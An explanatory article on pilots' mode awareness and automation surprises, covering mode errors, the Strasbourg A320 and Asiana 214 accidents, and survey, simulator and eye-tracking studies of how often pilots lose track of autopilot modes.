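# Mode Awareness and Automation Surprises When Control Shifts Between Human and Machine

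## What is a mode, and what does it mean to lose track of one?

A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules, so the same button press or outside event can have a different effect in another mode. Mode awareness is an operator's knowledge of which mode an automated system is in, what the system is doing and what it will do next. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, began to research mode awareness in earnest in the 1980s, when airlines began to fly aircraft whose computers could steer, climb and descend with little help from the pilots. Most of the evidence still comes from aviation, though operators also lose track of modes in cars, operating theatres and weapons systems.

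People also lose track of modes at home. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box, with a button to select each one. Someone watching a film has pressed the video button and then "play". The telephone rings and they press "mute", but nothing happens, because mute is a television command and the remote is still in video mode. The remote has no display, and its buttons look the same whichever was pressed last, so the viewer has to remember which mode it is in.

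### Modes in the cockpit

An airliner's autopilot works on the same principle. A pilot can set it to hold an altitude, a vertical speed (feet per minute up or down) or a flight path angle (degrees above or below the horizontal). If the headwind strengthens during a descent, an autopilot in vertical speed mode keeps the same rate of descent, and the path steepens because the aircraft covers less ground each minute. In flight path angle mode, the autopilot keeps the same slope, so the aircraft descends more slowly.

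Pilots choose modes and dial in target values on a panel below the windscreen, which Airbus calls the flight control unit. They read the result on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short text labels on each pilot's main display. The two are deliberately separate because a button press is only a request, and the autopilot may not be doing what the pilot requested. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the American aviation regulator's account of an accident discussed below, quotes a European certification condition that the crew must have an indication of the active mode and of every mode they have armed, and that the position of a selector button does not count as one.

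An armed mode becomes active only when a set condition is met. A pilot approaching a runway may arm the approach mode while the autopilot is still flying a fixed heading; when the aircraft reaches the radio beam that leads to the runway, the approach mode takes over. If the condition is never met, the mode stays armed. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, suggests that this may have happened to the Korean Airlines Boeing 747 that Soviet fighters shot down in 1983. The crew should have switched from a fixed heading to a track across the Pacific. Either they never did, or they armed the new mode but the aircraft never came within 7.5 miles of the track, as the mode required to become active.

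Mode changes also differ in what triggers them. In a commanded transition, the pilot selects a mode and the autopilot enters it. In an uncommanded transition, the machine changes mode without a direct instruction at that moment, for instance because the aircraft has reached a preset altitude or because the computers are keeping it out of an unsafe state. Some transitions fall in between, such as one that preceded the 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore, which Sarter and Woods (1993) discuss in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The aircraft entered a mode called "open descent", which sets the engines to idle and holds the selected speed by lowering the nose. One of at least three ways to enter it was to dial a lower altitude while the autopilot was already levelling off at the previous one. On Sarter and Woods's reading, the pilot did this without realising that the aircraft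 was within 200 feet of the earlier target. Because his instruction was about altitude, he had no particular reason to check the annunciator for a new mode. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

### Error, confusion and surprise

Three terms are worth distinguishing, though writers on the subject often use them loosely. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one, like pressing "mute" on the handset. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the operator's belief about the mode and its actual state or behaviour. An automation surprise occurs when a machine working as designed does something its operator did not expect. Every mode error therefore involves some confusion, but confusion can last a long time without an error.

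Degani once lost track of a mode in his own car. Driving on a wet night in slow traffic, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. Nothing on the dashboard showed that it was. During those miles he was confused about the mode but made no error, since his foot was on the pedal and the car did what he wanted. If he had touched the brake before his exit, the cruise control would have disengaged and he might never have found out. Instead, he made a mode error on the exit ramp when he lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast down to a low speed. The surprise came just below 40, when the cruise control cut in and the car surged into an empty junction.

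An operator who has correctly identified the active mode can still be surprised. When the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 entered service, Riley writes, pilots would adjust the vertical speed to smooth the last part of a climb or descent. The adjustment erased the altitude the pilot had chosen and put the autopilot into vertical speed mode, which does not level off at a selected altitude. A number of aircraft flew past their assigned altitudes. A pilot could have read the annunciator correctly just before touching the control and still have been surprised, because he did not know how the modes connect. Researchers call an operator's working picture of the machine a mental model, and it is usually simpler than the machine. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* accordingly treats failing to understand how a mode behaves and failing to predict what comes next as sources of trouble, along with misidentifying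 the current mode.

Pilots usually discover that they have lost track of the automation's mode from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays that report the automation's state, according to Woods and Sarter (1998) in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They notice that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to correct the problem. They may also not notice until the damage is done.

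### Two digits at Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud, about ten nautical miles short of the runway. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the aircraft began its final descent at the right place but descended at 3,300 feet per minute, when the published approach called for about 800.

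The approach sloped down at 5.5 per cent, which the captain correctly converted to 3.3 degrees in his briefing. On the A320's panel, one knob and one window served both path angle and vertical speed. A separate button in the middle of the panel switched between them and also changed the lateral reference, pairing heading with vertical speed and track over the ground with path angle. The window showed an angle as two digits with a decimal point, and a vertical speed as two digits in hundreds of feet per minute.

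Vertical speed equals ground speed times the tangent of the path angle. The aircraft's ground speed was about 170 knots, or roughly 17,200 feet per minute.

| | Path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degree | 100 feet per minute |
| Window after 33 clicks down from level | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent at 170 knots | about 990 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
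| Path angle at 170 knots | 3.3 degrees | about 11 degrees |

The commission's figure of 800 feet per minute assumes the slower speed normal for the approach. Turning the knob slightly more than one revolution set either a shallow or a steep descent, depending on the mode, and the two readings differed by a decimal point. Small letters in the window named the mode, but the digits were three times as large. Pilots were supposed to check their selections on the main display, but it did not show the selected vertical speed or angle.

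The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The Commission of Investigation did not claim to know why the captain dialled 33 in that mode, but in its chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) it judged two explanations "quite probable". The first is a mode error, in which the captain believed he had selected path angle but had either forgotten to press the switching button or pressed the wrong one. An identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude display to metres. The second is that he knew he was in vertical speed mode and mechanically entered the number he remembered from his briefing. This would not be a mode error as defined here, because his belief about the mode would have been correct. The commission considered a fault in the panel very improbable but did not rule it out.

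Retellings tend to overstate how sure the investigators were. Riley reports the mode error as fact, and the FAA's account says the investigators called it "highly probable", which is stronger than their own wording. It is safer to say that the shared window made a mode error easy to commit and hard to see, and that this crew may have committed one. The commission also worried about the design because the mix-up was common in training, and incident reports suggested that in airline service it went unnoticed for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. Later A320 panels show vertical speed with two more zeros, so a pilot who makes the same selection sees -3300.

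Whichever explanation is right, neither pilot corrected the descent, which lasted just under a minute. The captain noticed the speed rising and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. About fifteen seconds before impact he remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the approach track. If there was a mode error at Strasbourg, no automation surprise alerted the pilots to it in time.

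### Who has control

Control authority is the power to determine what a system does at a given moment, and the human, the machine or both together may hold it. It is distinct from the mode, though the two often change together. When a driver presses "set" on a cruise control, the mode changes and authority over the car's speed passes from the driver to the machine. An autopilot that goes from descending to holding an altitude also changes mode, but it keeps control.

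That last change is an operator-invoked shift, because the human starts it. In a system-invoked shift, the machine starts the change when some condition is met. Degani's drive contained both. He deliberately handed over control of the speed by setting the cruise control and took it back by pressing the accelerator. The car then took over again by itself when it slowed to 40. Andre and Degani point out that this was the only automatic transition in the system. They also show that the driver could not have foreseen it by looking at the controls, because their settings were the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged but overridden by the accelerator.

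Some air defence weapons, which fire interceptors at aircraft and missiles, have engagement modes that determine who has authority over firing. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only when a human authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it. The American Patriot system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has both modes. Doing nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode. A crew member who waits for more information, believing the weapon is in semi-automatic mode when it is in automatic, has made a mode error even though they have taken no action.

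### Where the concepts come from

Early work on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices, such as word processors, and with people who typed or pressed the wrong thing. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) sorted about 1,000 everyday and professional slips, 200 of them from his own collection, by their presumed mental origin. He classed mode errors as misreadings of the situation, in which a person forms an intention that would suit the situation they think they are in but is actually in a different one. In one of his examples, a user of an experimental text editor who typed "edit" to insert the word in a manuscript while the program was in command mode would destroy the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

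Unlike a text editor of that sort, cockpit automation does not wait for its user. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami was among the first to ask airline pilots about working with it. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed crews of the Boeing 757 at two American airlines for three years. They were enthusiastic about the aircraft in general but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener summed up the questions he heard most often in highly automated cockpits: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

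Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, added a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode? They argued that Norman's concept no longer covered the problem. With a word processor, losing track of the mode does no harm until the user types something. An autopilot can carry out a long sequence of actions and change modes along the way, so a pilot who has lost track can get into trouble by failing to step in. A second pilot may also have changed the settings in the meantime. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from the single wrong action to the ability to continuously follow and anticipate the machine, which they called mode awareness. They based the argument on automation surprises that airline pilots had described to them, observations of pilots converting to the new cockpits, and a simulator experiment with twenty airline pilots. Most of the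 difficulties they saw in the experiment came from poor mode awareness or gaps in the pilots' mental models.

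## How often do pilots misjudge the mode, and how is it measured?

A flight recorder stores the autopilot's mode but not the mode the pilot believes it is in, so researchers have to measure mode confusion indirectly. They have questioned pilots, tested them in simulator scenarios designed to induce errors, tracked their eye movements and read incident and accident reports. Their results range from two episodes per pilot per year to errors by four out of five pilots, largely because the studies count different things.

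### Asking pilots

The oldest figures come from Wiener's study of Boeing 757 crews, in which volunteers rated their agreement with a list of statements in 1986 and 1987. Sarter and Woods report that, among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. They also report that about 20 per cent of this group agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it.

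Sarter and Woods then put both statements to pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent said the automation still surprised them and 45 per cent said there were modes or features they did not understand. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 72 per cent reported surprises and 54 per cent reported gaps in understanding, compared with 42 and 11 per cent of the 19 who had flown such an aircraft before. Pilots returned only about 15 per cent of the 887 questionnaires, and those who had had problems with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

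Sarter and Woods mainly wanted the stories. Twenty-eight reports concerned uncommanded mode transitions. Most often, the automation had left vertical speed mode because the chosen rate of climb or descent was taking the aircraft outside its speed range. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, in which the autopilot follows a climb or descent profile calculated by the computer. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 and had not corrected the figure in the computer. When the aircraft reached the displayed point for starting down, it did not descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots had worked out why and begun the descent, the computer needed a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the profile.

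For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1998), Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated fifteen of Wiener's statements at another large American airline and received 562 usable replies from 2,909 questionnaires. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement about surprises averaged 3.37, slightly lower than among Wiener's pilots, and the one about modes not understood averaged 2.48. The second average is misleading because the answers formed two clusters, one of pilots who agreed and one of pilots who disagreed. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer gaps in their understanding, but total flying hours showed no such link.

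Hutchins and colleagues also added their own statement, that the pilot "always consult[s] the flight mode annunciator" to find out the mode. It scored 3.61. They had expected some pilots to report what they were supposed to do, and several respondents wrote in the margin that they did not always look but knew they should. A further statement, that the pilot always knows which mode is active, scored 3.72. This score is even harder to interpret, because a pilot who is wrong about the mode usually does not know it.

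None of these surveys shows how often surprises happen. A pilot who was surprised once last year and one who is surprised every week can both tick "agree". De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, therefore asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about frequency and found about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. They estimated that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, found an average of 2.01 mode confusions a year among 145 pilots. Less experienced pilots were more prone to them, and most occurred in the final stages of flight.

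The two results are similar, but the Brazilian pilots counted mode confusions and the Dutch pilots counted surprises. De Boer and Hurts asked when each pilot had last exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and such a surprise can be very minor. One pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach after he had reprogrammed it. He knew why it did so and was surprised only for a fraction of a second.

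Some of the events may not have been automation surprises. In 63 per cent of the Dutch cases, the pilot named a system malfunction as one of the causes. If these pilots were right, the machine was not working as designed. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a second analysis of the same questionnaire, treats these answers as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems are highly reliable. This is plausible, but the questionnaire cannot confirm it.

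The second analysis also reports that 89 per cent of the pilots discovered the surprise themselves. An alerting system drew attention to it in 7 per cent of cases, a colleague in 5 per cent, and air traffic control in none. These figures are not very reassuring, because pilots can only recall surprises they know about. Degani, who forgot his cruise control was on, would have had nothing to report in a questionnaire if he had touched the brake before the exit.

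### Testing pilots in a simulator

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the true mode and can create situations that a pilot may not meet in years of ordinary flying. Sarter and Woods did this with twenty airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator that had the relevant instruments but did not move. Fourteen of the pilots already flew the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their conversion training and had no hours in such cockpits.

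Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer behind them noted what the pilot did and said. Sarter and Woods had built the flight around difficulties they found in their survey and while watching crews in training. Some probes were events during the flight. The instructor, as controller, took the aircraft off its programmed route and then cleared it to rejoin. During a climb, the instructor pulled on the control column, which replaced the active climb mode with one that holds the rate of climb set by the column. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. Near the end, the glideslope (the radio beam that gives an aircraft the correct slope down to the runway) failed. Other probes were questions that the experimenters asked at quiet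 moments, such as what the annunciator would show next or what would happen if the automatic throttle failed now.

Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. On seven other tasks, more than fourteen showed deficiencies.

One of the seven was to explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. At the start of the takeoff roll, the pilot pushes the thrust levers part of the way forward and presses a button, and the automatic throttle drives them to takeoff thrust. It keeps driving them there until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, then changes to a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. A pilot who aborts at 40 knots by pulling the levers back must therefore also disconnect the automatic throttle, or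 it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the twenty said they would pull back the levers, reverse the thrust and brake. When the experimenters asked about disconnecting, three realised they had left it out, and two said they might hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who had mentioned disconnecting unprompted, one thought it was merely standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

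| Task or question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle; 16 left it out |
| Name the two main throttle annunciations during the takeoff roll | 5 named both, 12 one, 3 neither |
| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew the height, 8 knew only that it depended on height, 7 did not know or were wrong |
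| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 3 knew two, 7 mixed working and useless methods, 7 knew none |
| Say how the autopilot holds its speed in two types of vertical navigation descent | 9 knew for the first type, 8 for the second |
| Say where each type of descent ends | 12 knew for the first type, 9 for the second |

The seventh task concerned the glideslope failure. Just over half the pilots could say what the loss would do at the height where it happened, but only 15 per cent could say what it would do below 1,500 feet. (The percentages that Sarter and Woods give for this task fit a group of 13 pilots better than a group of 20.)

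As the table shows, the "more than 70 per cent" figure comes from strict scoring. Twelve pilots knew where one type of descent ends, so that task can only belong on the list if Sarter and Woods counted a pilot as deficient for missing either half of the question. Much of the list also tests what pilots could explain rather than what they would do. Nobody actually aborted a takeoff, and a pilot who felt the levers move forward under his hand might well have held them back.

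The pilots' actions during the flight are stronger evidence. Eight of the twenty, including five of the experienced ones, engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage the mode that would use the new targets they had entered. Two of the fourteen experienced pilots each did this once. When the glideslope failed, its symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display.

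Sarter and Woods concluded that surveys understate the problem, because pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of. After the experiment, one pilot told them that he had never thought about the situation before. The comparison between the survey and the experiment is loose, since they involved different people and different questions. But pilots rarely abort a takeoff below 64 knots, and a pilot who has never had to do it has had no chance to find out that his idea of how the throttle works is wrong.

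*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested how quickly pilots would detect the kind of mode error suspected at Strasbourg. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They called out their settings to an experimenter, who acted as the second pilot and entered them. The pilots believed the study was about landing in poor visibility with a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight data against the view ahead. On the fourth approach, the experimenter selected vertical speed instead of flight path angle, and the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet per minute rather than follow a 3.2-degree slope.

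One pilot saw the nose drop and had the mode corrected at once. Another took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were about 500 feet above the ground and descending too fast to avoid it. The remaining four did nothing before the simulated aircraft hit the ground. All twelve noticed something was wrong and worried about the rate of descent and the rising speed. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, much as the captain at Strasbourg extended the airbrakes. Only the first pilot identified the wrong mode, although the main display and the control panel both showed it.

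None of the twelve had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, the cover story drew their attention away from the instruments, and the simulator gave no ground proximity warning. Pilots who knew the aircraft would probably have done better. The experiment shows that a pilot can be alarmed by what the aircraft is doing and still not connect it to the mode, even with the mode's name in view. It doesn't measure how often pilots select the wrong mode, because the experimenter made the error for them.

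### Tracking their eyes

Pilots are supposed to learn of mode changes from the flight mode annunciator, and a camera can record whether they look at it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that used this method with twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines. Each pilot flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a stationary simulator, with an experimenter in the other seat. The flight included a runway change, altered altitude restrictions and a detour that took the aircraft out of its programmed modes. Three times, the researchers also put a false label on the annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice that it did not match what the aircraft was doing. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental model of the automation.

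The pilots usually spent less than 5 per cent of their viewing time on the annunciator, according to Albano and colleagues' summary of results that Mumaw and his co-workers published in 2001. A pilot who glanced at the right times could still keep up with every mode change, because reading a label of a few letters takes only a moment. The timing of the glances matters more than their total duration, so the research team planned to examine where pilots looked after each event as well as their averages for each phase of flight.

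When the mode changes on a Boeing display, a green box briefly appears around the new label. In a paper presented in 2004, Boeing researchers wrote that the company's research indicated that "30–40 percent of these changes go undetected" (quoted in Rosenkrans, 2008, *Autoflight Audit*). The quoted passage does not give the number of pilots observed or the criterion for counting a change as undetected. It is easier to establish that a pilot never looked at a change than that he looked at it and failed to register it.

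Pilots can look at the right display without noticing what it shows, as did those in Sarter and Woods's experiment who took minutes to notice the missing glideslope. They can also know that a mode has changed without having read the label. Albano and colleagues cite an argument by Polson and Javaux (2001) that crews learn to recognise a mode from the whole pattern that comes with it, including throttle movement, thrust indications and the aircraft's response. This usually works for a mode the pilot has just selected, but it helps less with an unexpected transition or with two modes that make the aircraft behave the same way for a while.

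### Counting incidents and accidents

Vakil and colleagues (1995), as summarised by Albano and colleagues, reviewed 300 reports from ordinary flights that American pilots and other aviation staff had filed under a voluntary scheme. They classed 184 (61 per cent) as mode confusion or difficulty recognising the mode. Of the reports they classified, 62.7 per cent concerned the vertical path and speed, which agrees with what pilots told Sarter and Woods about vertical navigation.

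The 61 per cent is a share of reports, so it depends on which events pilots thought worth reporting and which reports the researchers chose to read. Pilots mostly file reports when something has gone visibly wrong, and Sarter and Woods noted that such reports cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety.

Two of the reports that Rosenkrans reproduces, both from 2007, illustrate this effect. In the first, a DC-9 co-pilot was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot from altitude hold into a climb mode. Neither pilot noticed until the altitude alert sounded 250 feet too high. In the second, a Boeing 737-700 was turning to a new heading when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The active mode changed from one that turns the aircraft to a selected heading to one that follows the control column, and the crew did not notice. They went about 70 degrees off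 course before a controller gave them a corrective heading. No pilot in the Dutch survey mentioned a controller discovering a surprise. Controllers step in when an aircraft strays, and those are the cases in which pilots are likely to file a report.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has ordered two broad reviews of the evidence. The first followed the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. A team of American and European regulators and NASA staff, with advisers from three universities, reviewed the main Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker airliners of the time. The FAA published the team's findings as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). Accidents were too rare to show where the weak points were, so the team also studied incidents, errors, training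 difficulties and published experiments, and met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. The report described "a universal message of concern" about mode awareness in every aircraft it covered. It found these weaknesses across the fleet, to varying degrees, including in types that had not crashed.

The second review came from a joint government and industry group set up in 2006. By then, manufacturers and airlines had had a decade to respond to the first. According to Albano and colleagues, the group concluded in 2013 that mode confusion was still leading to errors. Wings Magazine's *Is automation eroding pilots' skills?* (2013) adds that the group linked crashes both to lost flying skills and to pilots being startled by unexpected automation behaviour. Together the reviews are good evidence that the problem is widespread and persisted for at least seventeen years. They don't measure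 how often it occurs, since the first team in particular looked for difficulties and collected them from people who had reason to raise them.

Accidents involving mode confusion are also difficult to count, because whoever reads the reports to classify them already knows how each flight ended. Woods and Sarter point out that a reader who knows the outcome sees at once which piece of information was critical and wonders how the crew could have missed it. The crew had that information among a great deal else, with nothing to mark it as important. Such accidents also develop in stages and have several contributing causes, so a reader can find many points at which a small change would have saved the aircraft. If the annunciator showed the actual mode throughout, the reader may be tempted to treat the crew's failure to notice it as the decisive point.

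An FAA-funded website that collects evidence on problems with cockpit automation treated the Strasbourg accident as its most compelling proof that poor mode awareness can kill. According to Rosenkrans, it listed as a finding that the crew believed a different mode was selected. Anyone who counts accidents from such a source will record Strasbourg as a definite mode error, even though the investigators left two explanations open.

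Hindsight can also hide cases in which pilots misjudged the mode. Woods and Sarter say that human performance contributes to 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, but they object to the conclusion that people are the problem. A coder who records only "pilot error" leaves out what the pilot believed about the mode. Accident counts can therefore be too high or too low, and the cockpit voice recording helps only if the pilots happened to talk about what they thought the aircraft was doing.

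### Why the percentages are not rates per flight

Most of the figures above are not rates per flight, hour or mode change. The 67 per cent is the share of questionnaire respondents who had been surprised at some time, not the share of flights that contain a surprise. The 80 per cent is the share of pilots who left out the automatic throttle when asked one particular question. To turn it into a risk per flight, one would have to multiply it by the frequency of aborted takeoffs below 64 knots and by the chance that a pilot whose levers moved forward again would fail to stop them.

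The Dutch survey comes closest to giving an overall rate of surprises. The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, or up to about 340 a year, so three surprises a year amount to roughly one per hundred flights. This estimate depends on pilots' memories and a broad definition of surprise. The French commission's figure of one unnoticed mix-up per 100,000 flying hours covers a much narrower event and would be higher if it included unreported mix-ups.

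Boeing's estimate uses a different denominator, the number of mode changes. If a pilot saw five highlighted changes on each flight, a figure chosen purely for illustration, 340 flights a year would bring 1,700 changes. If 30 to 40 per cent went undetected, the pilot would miss between 500 and 700 of them. The Dutch pilots remembered three surprises. The two figures come from different airlines and aircraft, but those differences can't explain such a wide gap.

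Most missed mode changes evidently cause no surprise that a pilot remembers. He must have expected many of them, such as levelling off at the altitude he selected, so his idea of the mode stays correct even though he never read the new label. Others may leave him with a wrong idea that makes no difference before the next change corrects it. Similarly, Woods and Sarter saw crews have a variety of problems in full simulations, but found that in airline service the same problems occurred only occasionally and mostly without significant consequences. They attribute this to crews' skill at working around awkward automation, and to the number of other things that usually have to go wrong at the same time, such as fatigue, an unfamiliar situation or poor coordination between the pilots.

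## Why do trained operators lose track of the mode?

According to Woods and Sarter, automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction just beforehand, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A pilot who understands the automation well can often predict a mode change without a display, and a good display can make up for a gap in the pilot's knowledge. The crew of a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013 had neither a good understanding of the automation nor a good display.

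### What makes a mode hard to follow

Some modes differ in ways that rarely matter. The 777's automatic throttle, or autothrottle, had five modes, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the American accident investigators' report on the crash, which Albright quotes at length in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*. In speed mode (SPD on the pilots' displays), the autothrottle adjusted thrust to keep the selected airspeed. The other four modes did not control airspeed, and two of them, IDLE and HOLD, could leave the thrust levers fully back. In IDLE, the autothrottle drove the levers there. In HOLD, it cut power to its own motors, so the levers stayed wherever they were. If they were already fully back, a pilot could not tell HOLD from IDLE by looking at them.

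Pilots also do not learn every mode in training. Woods and Sarter found that airlines taught a set of "basic" modes, which varied by airline, and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Modes with the same function had different names in different cockpits.

A single control can have different effects in different modes, as the shared knob did at Strasbourg. The 777's speed selector was another example. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot held the chosen rate of descent and the autothrottle controlled the speed, so selecting a lower speed reduced thrust but didn't change the rate of descent. In "flight level change", a mode for climbing or descending to a selected altitude, the autopilot controlled the speed by raising or lowering the nose. Selecting a lower speed during a descent therefore raised the nose and slowed the descent.

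Reaching a target is one of several triggers for uncommanded transitions. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, includes an example among five puzzles put to airline pilots. A controller clears an aircraft to climb, and the pilot sets the new altitude. Just as the autopilot begins to level off, the controller gives a different altitude, below the aircraft. The pilot sets that too, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Mauro and colleagues explain that the autopilot had already entered its altitude capture mode, in which it did not respond to the new setting. The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and climb, and the pilot cannot set it. Only 49 per cent of the pilots gave consistently acceptable explanations.

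A protection limit or another onboard system can also trigger a mode transition. The 737s in Sarter and Woods's survey dropped out of vertical speed mode because of a protection limit. During a test flight of the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle worked much like the 777's, a traffic-avoidance event interrupted a flight level change and the autothrottle went into HOLD. Aviation Week's *777 Autothrottle Design Highlighted Asiana Crash* reports that the FAA pilot on board saw the speed falling and let it fall further, expecting the autothrottle to intervene, but it did not.

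Armed modes delay the effect of a pilot's instruction. In another of Mauro and colleagues' puzzles, a pilot flying towards the radio beam that leads to the runway arms the mode that captures it, but the aircraft is approaching at a sharp angle. It flies through the beam and turns back towards it from the other side. For this puzzle, 83 per cent of the pilots gave consistently acceptable explanations, probably because a pilot flying by hand would overshoot for the same reason. A preset target can also have a delayed effect. A target altitude above the aircraft has no effect while the aircraft descends in vertical speed mode, but the aircraft will climb towards it if the pilot then selects flight level change.

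Finally, a mode's label may give little idea of what the mode does. A pilot could easily think HOLD means the autothrottle is holding the speed, when it means the autothrottle has stopped moving the levers. To understand the flight mode annunciator, pilots must already know the rules behind each abbreviation. Woods and Sarter called its labels "crude indications of automation activities" and doubted that small changes to them would help much.

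### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 the Asiana 777 was approaching San Francisco from Seoul in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The instructor beside him was in command of the aircraft and was on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from behind them. The runway's glideslope was out of service, and the trainee had never flown a visual approach without one in a 777 outside the simulator.

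The crew's difficulties began about fourteen miles out, when a controller told them to slow to 180 knots. The aircraft was in flight level change mode, so when the trainee dialled in the lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose and the descent rate fell to about 300 feet per minute. He changed to vertical speed mode but did not keep a steep enough descent selected for long enough. Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was still about 400 feet too high. By then he had also set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing and climb.

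The trainee then switched back to flight level change, apparently to descend faster. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that William Bramble, the NTSB's senior human performance investigator, thought the trainee had forgotten the 3,000-foot altitude he had set less than a minute before. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb, raising the nose and moving the thrust levers forward. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. The autothrottle changed to HOLD because he had overridden it by hand.

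| Seconds before impact | Event | Autothrottle mode displayed | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Trainee selects flight level change | SPD changes to THR (thrust for a climb) | 172 |
| 81 | Autopilot disconnected | THR | 169 |
| 77 | Thrust levers reach idle | THR changes to HOLD | about 165 |
| 35 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | HOLD | 137 |
| 11 | Low-speed alert sounds | HOLD | 114 |
| 7 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD, then THR two seconds later | about 110 |

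At 500 feet the aircraft was descending too fast, and its engines were turning at 24 per cent of their reference speed instead of about 56. The approach looked better than it was because the aircraft had just slowed to its target speed of 137 knots and was almost on the correct slope. The thrust levers were still at idle, so the speed continued to fall. The aircraft hit the seawall at about 106 knots, and three of the 307 people on board died.

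The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle would keep the selected speed whenever it was on. If a pilot overrode the levers, he said, it would take over again when the pilot let go. He had also expected it to apply full thrust at the minimum speed, as he believed a similar protection did on the A320, which he had flown before. FlightGlobal reports that he was "astonished" when the autothrottle did not maintain the speed.

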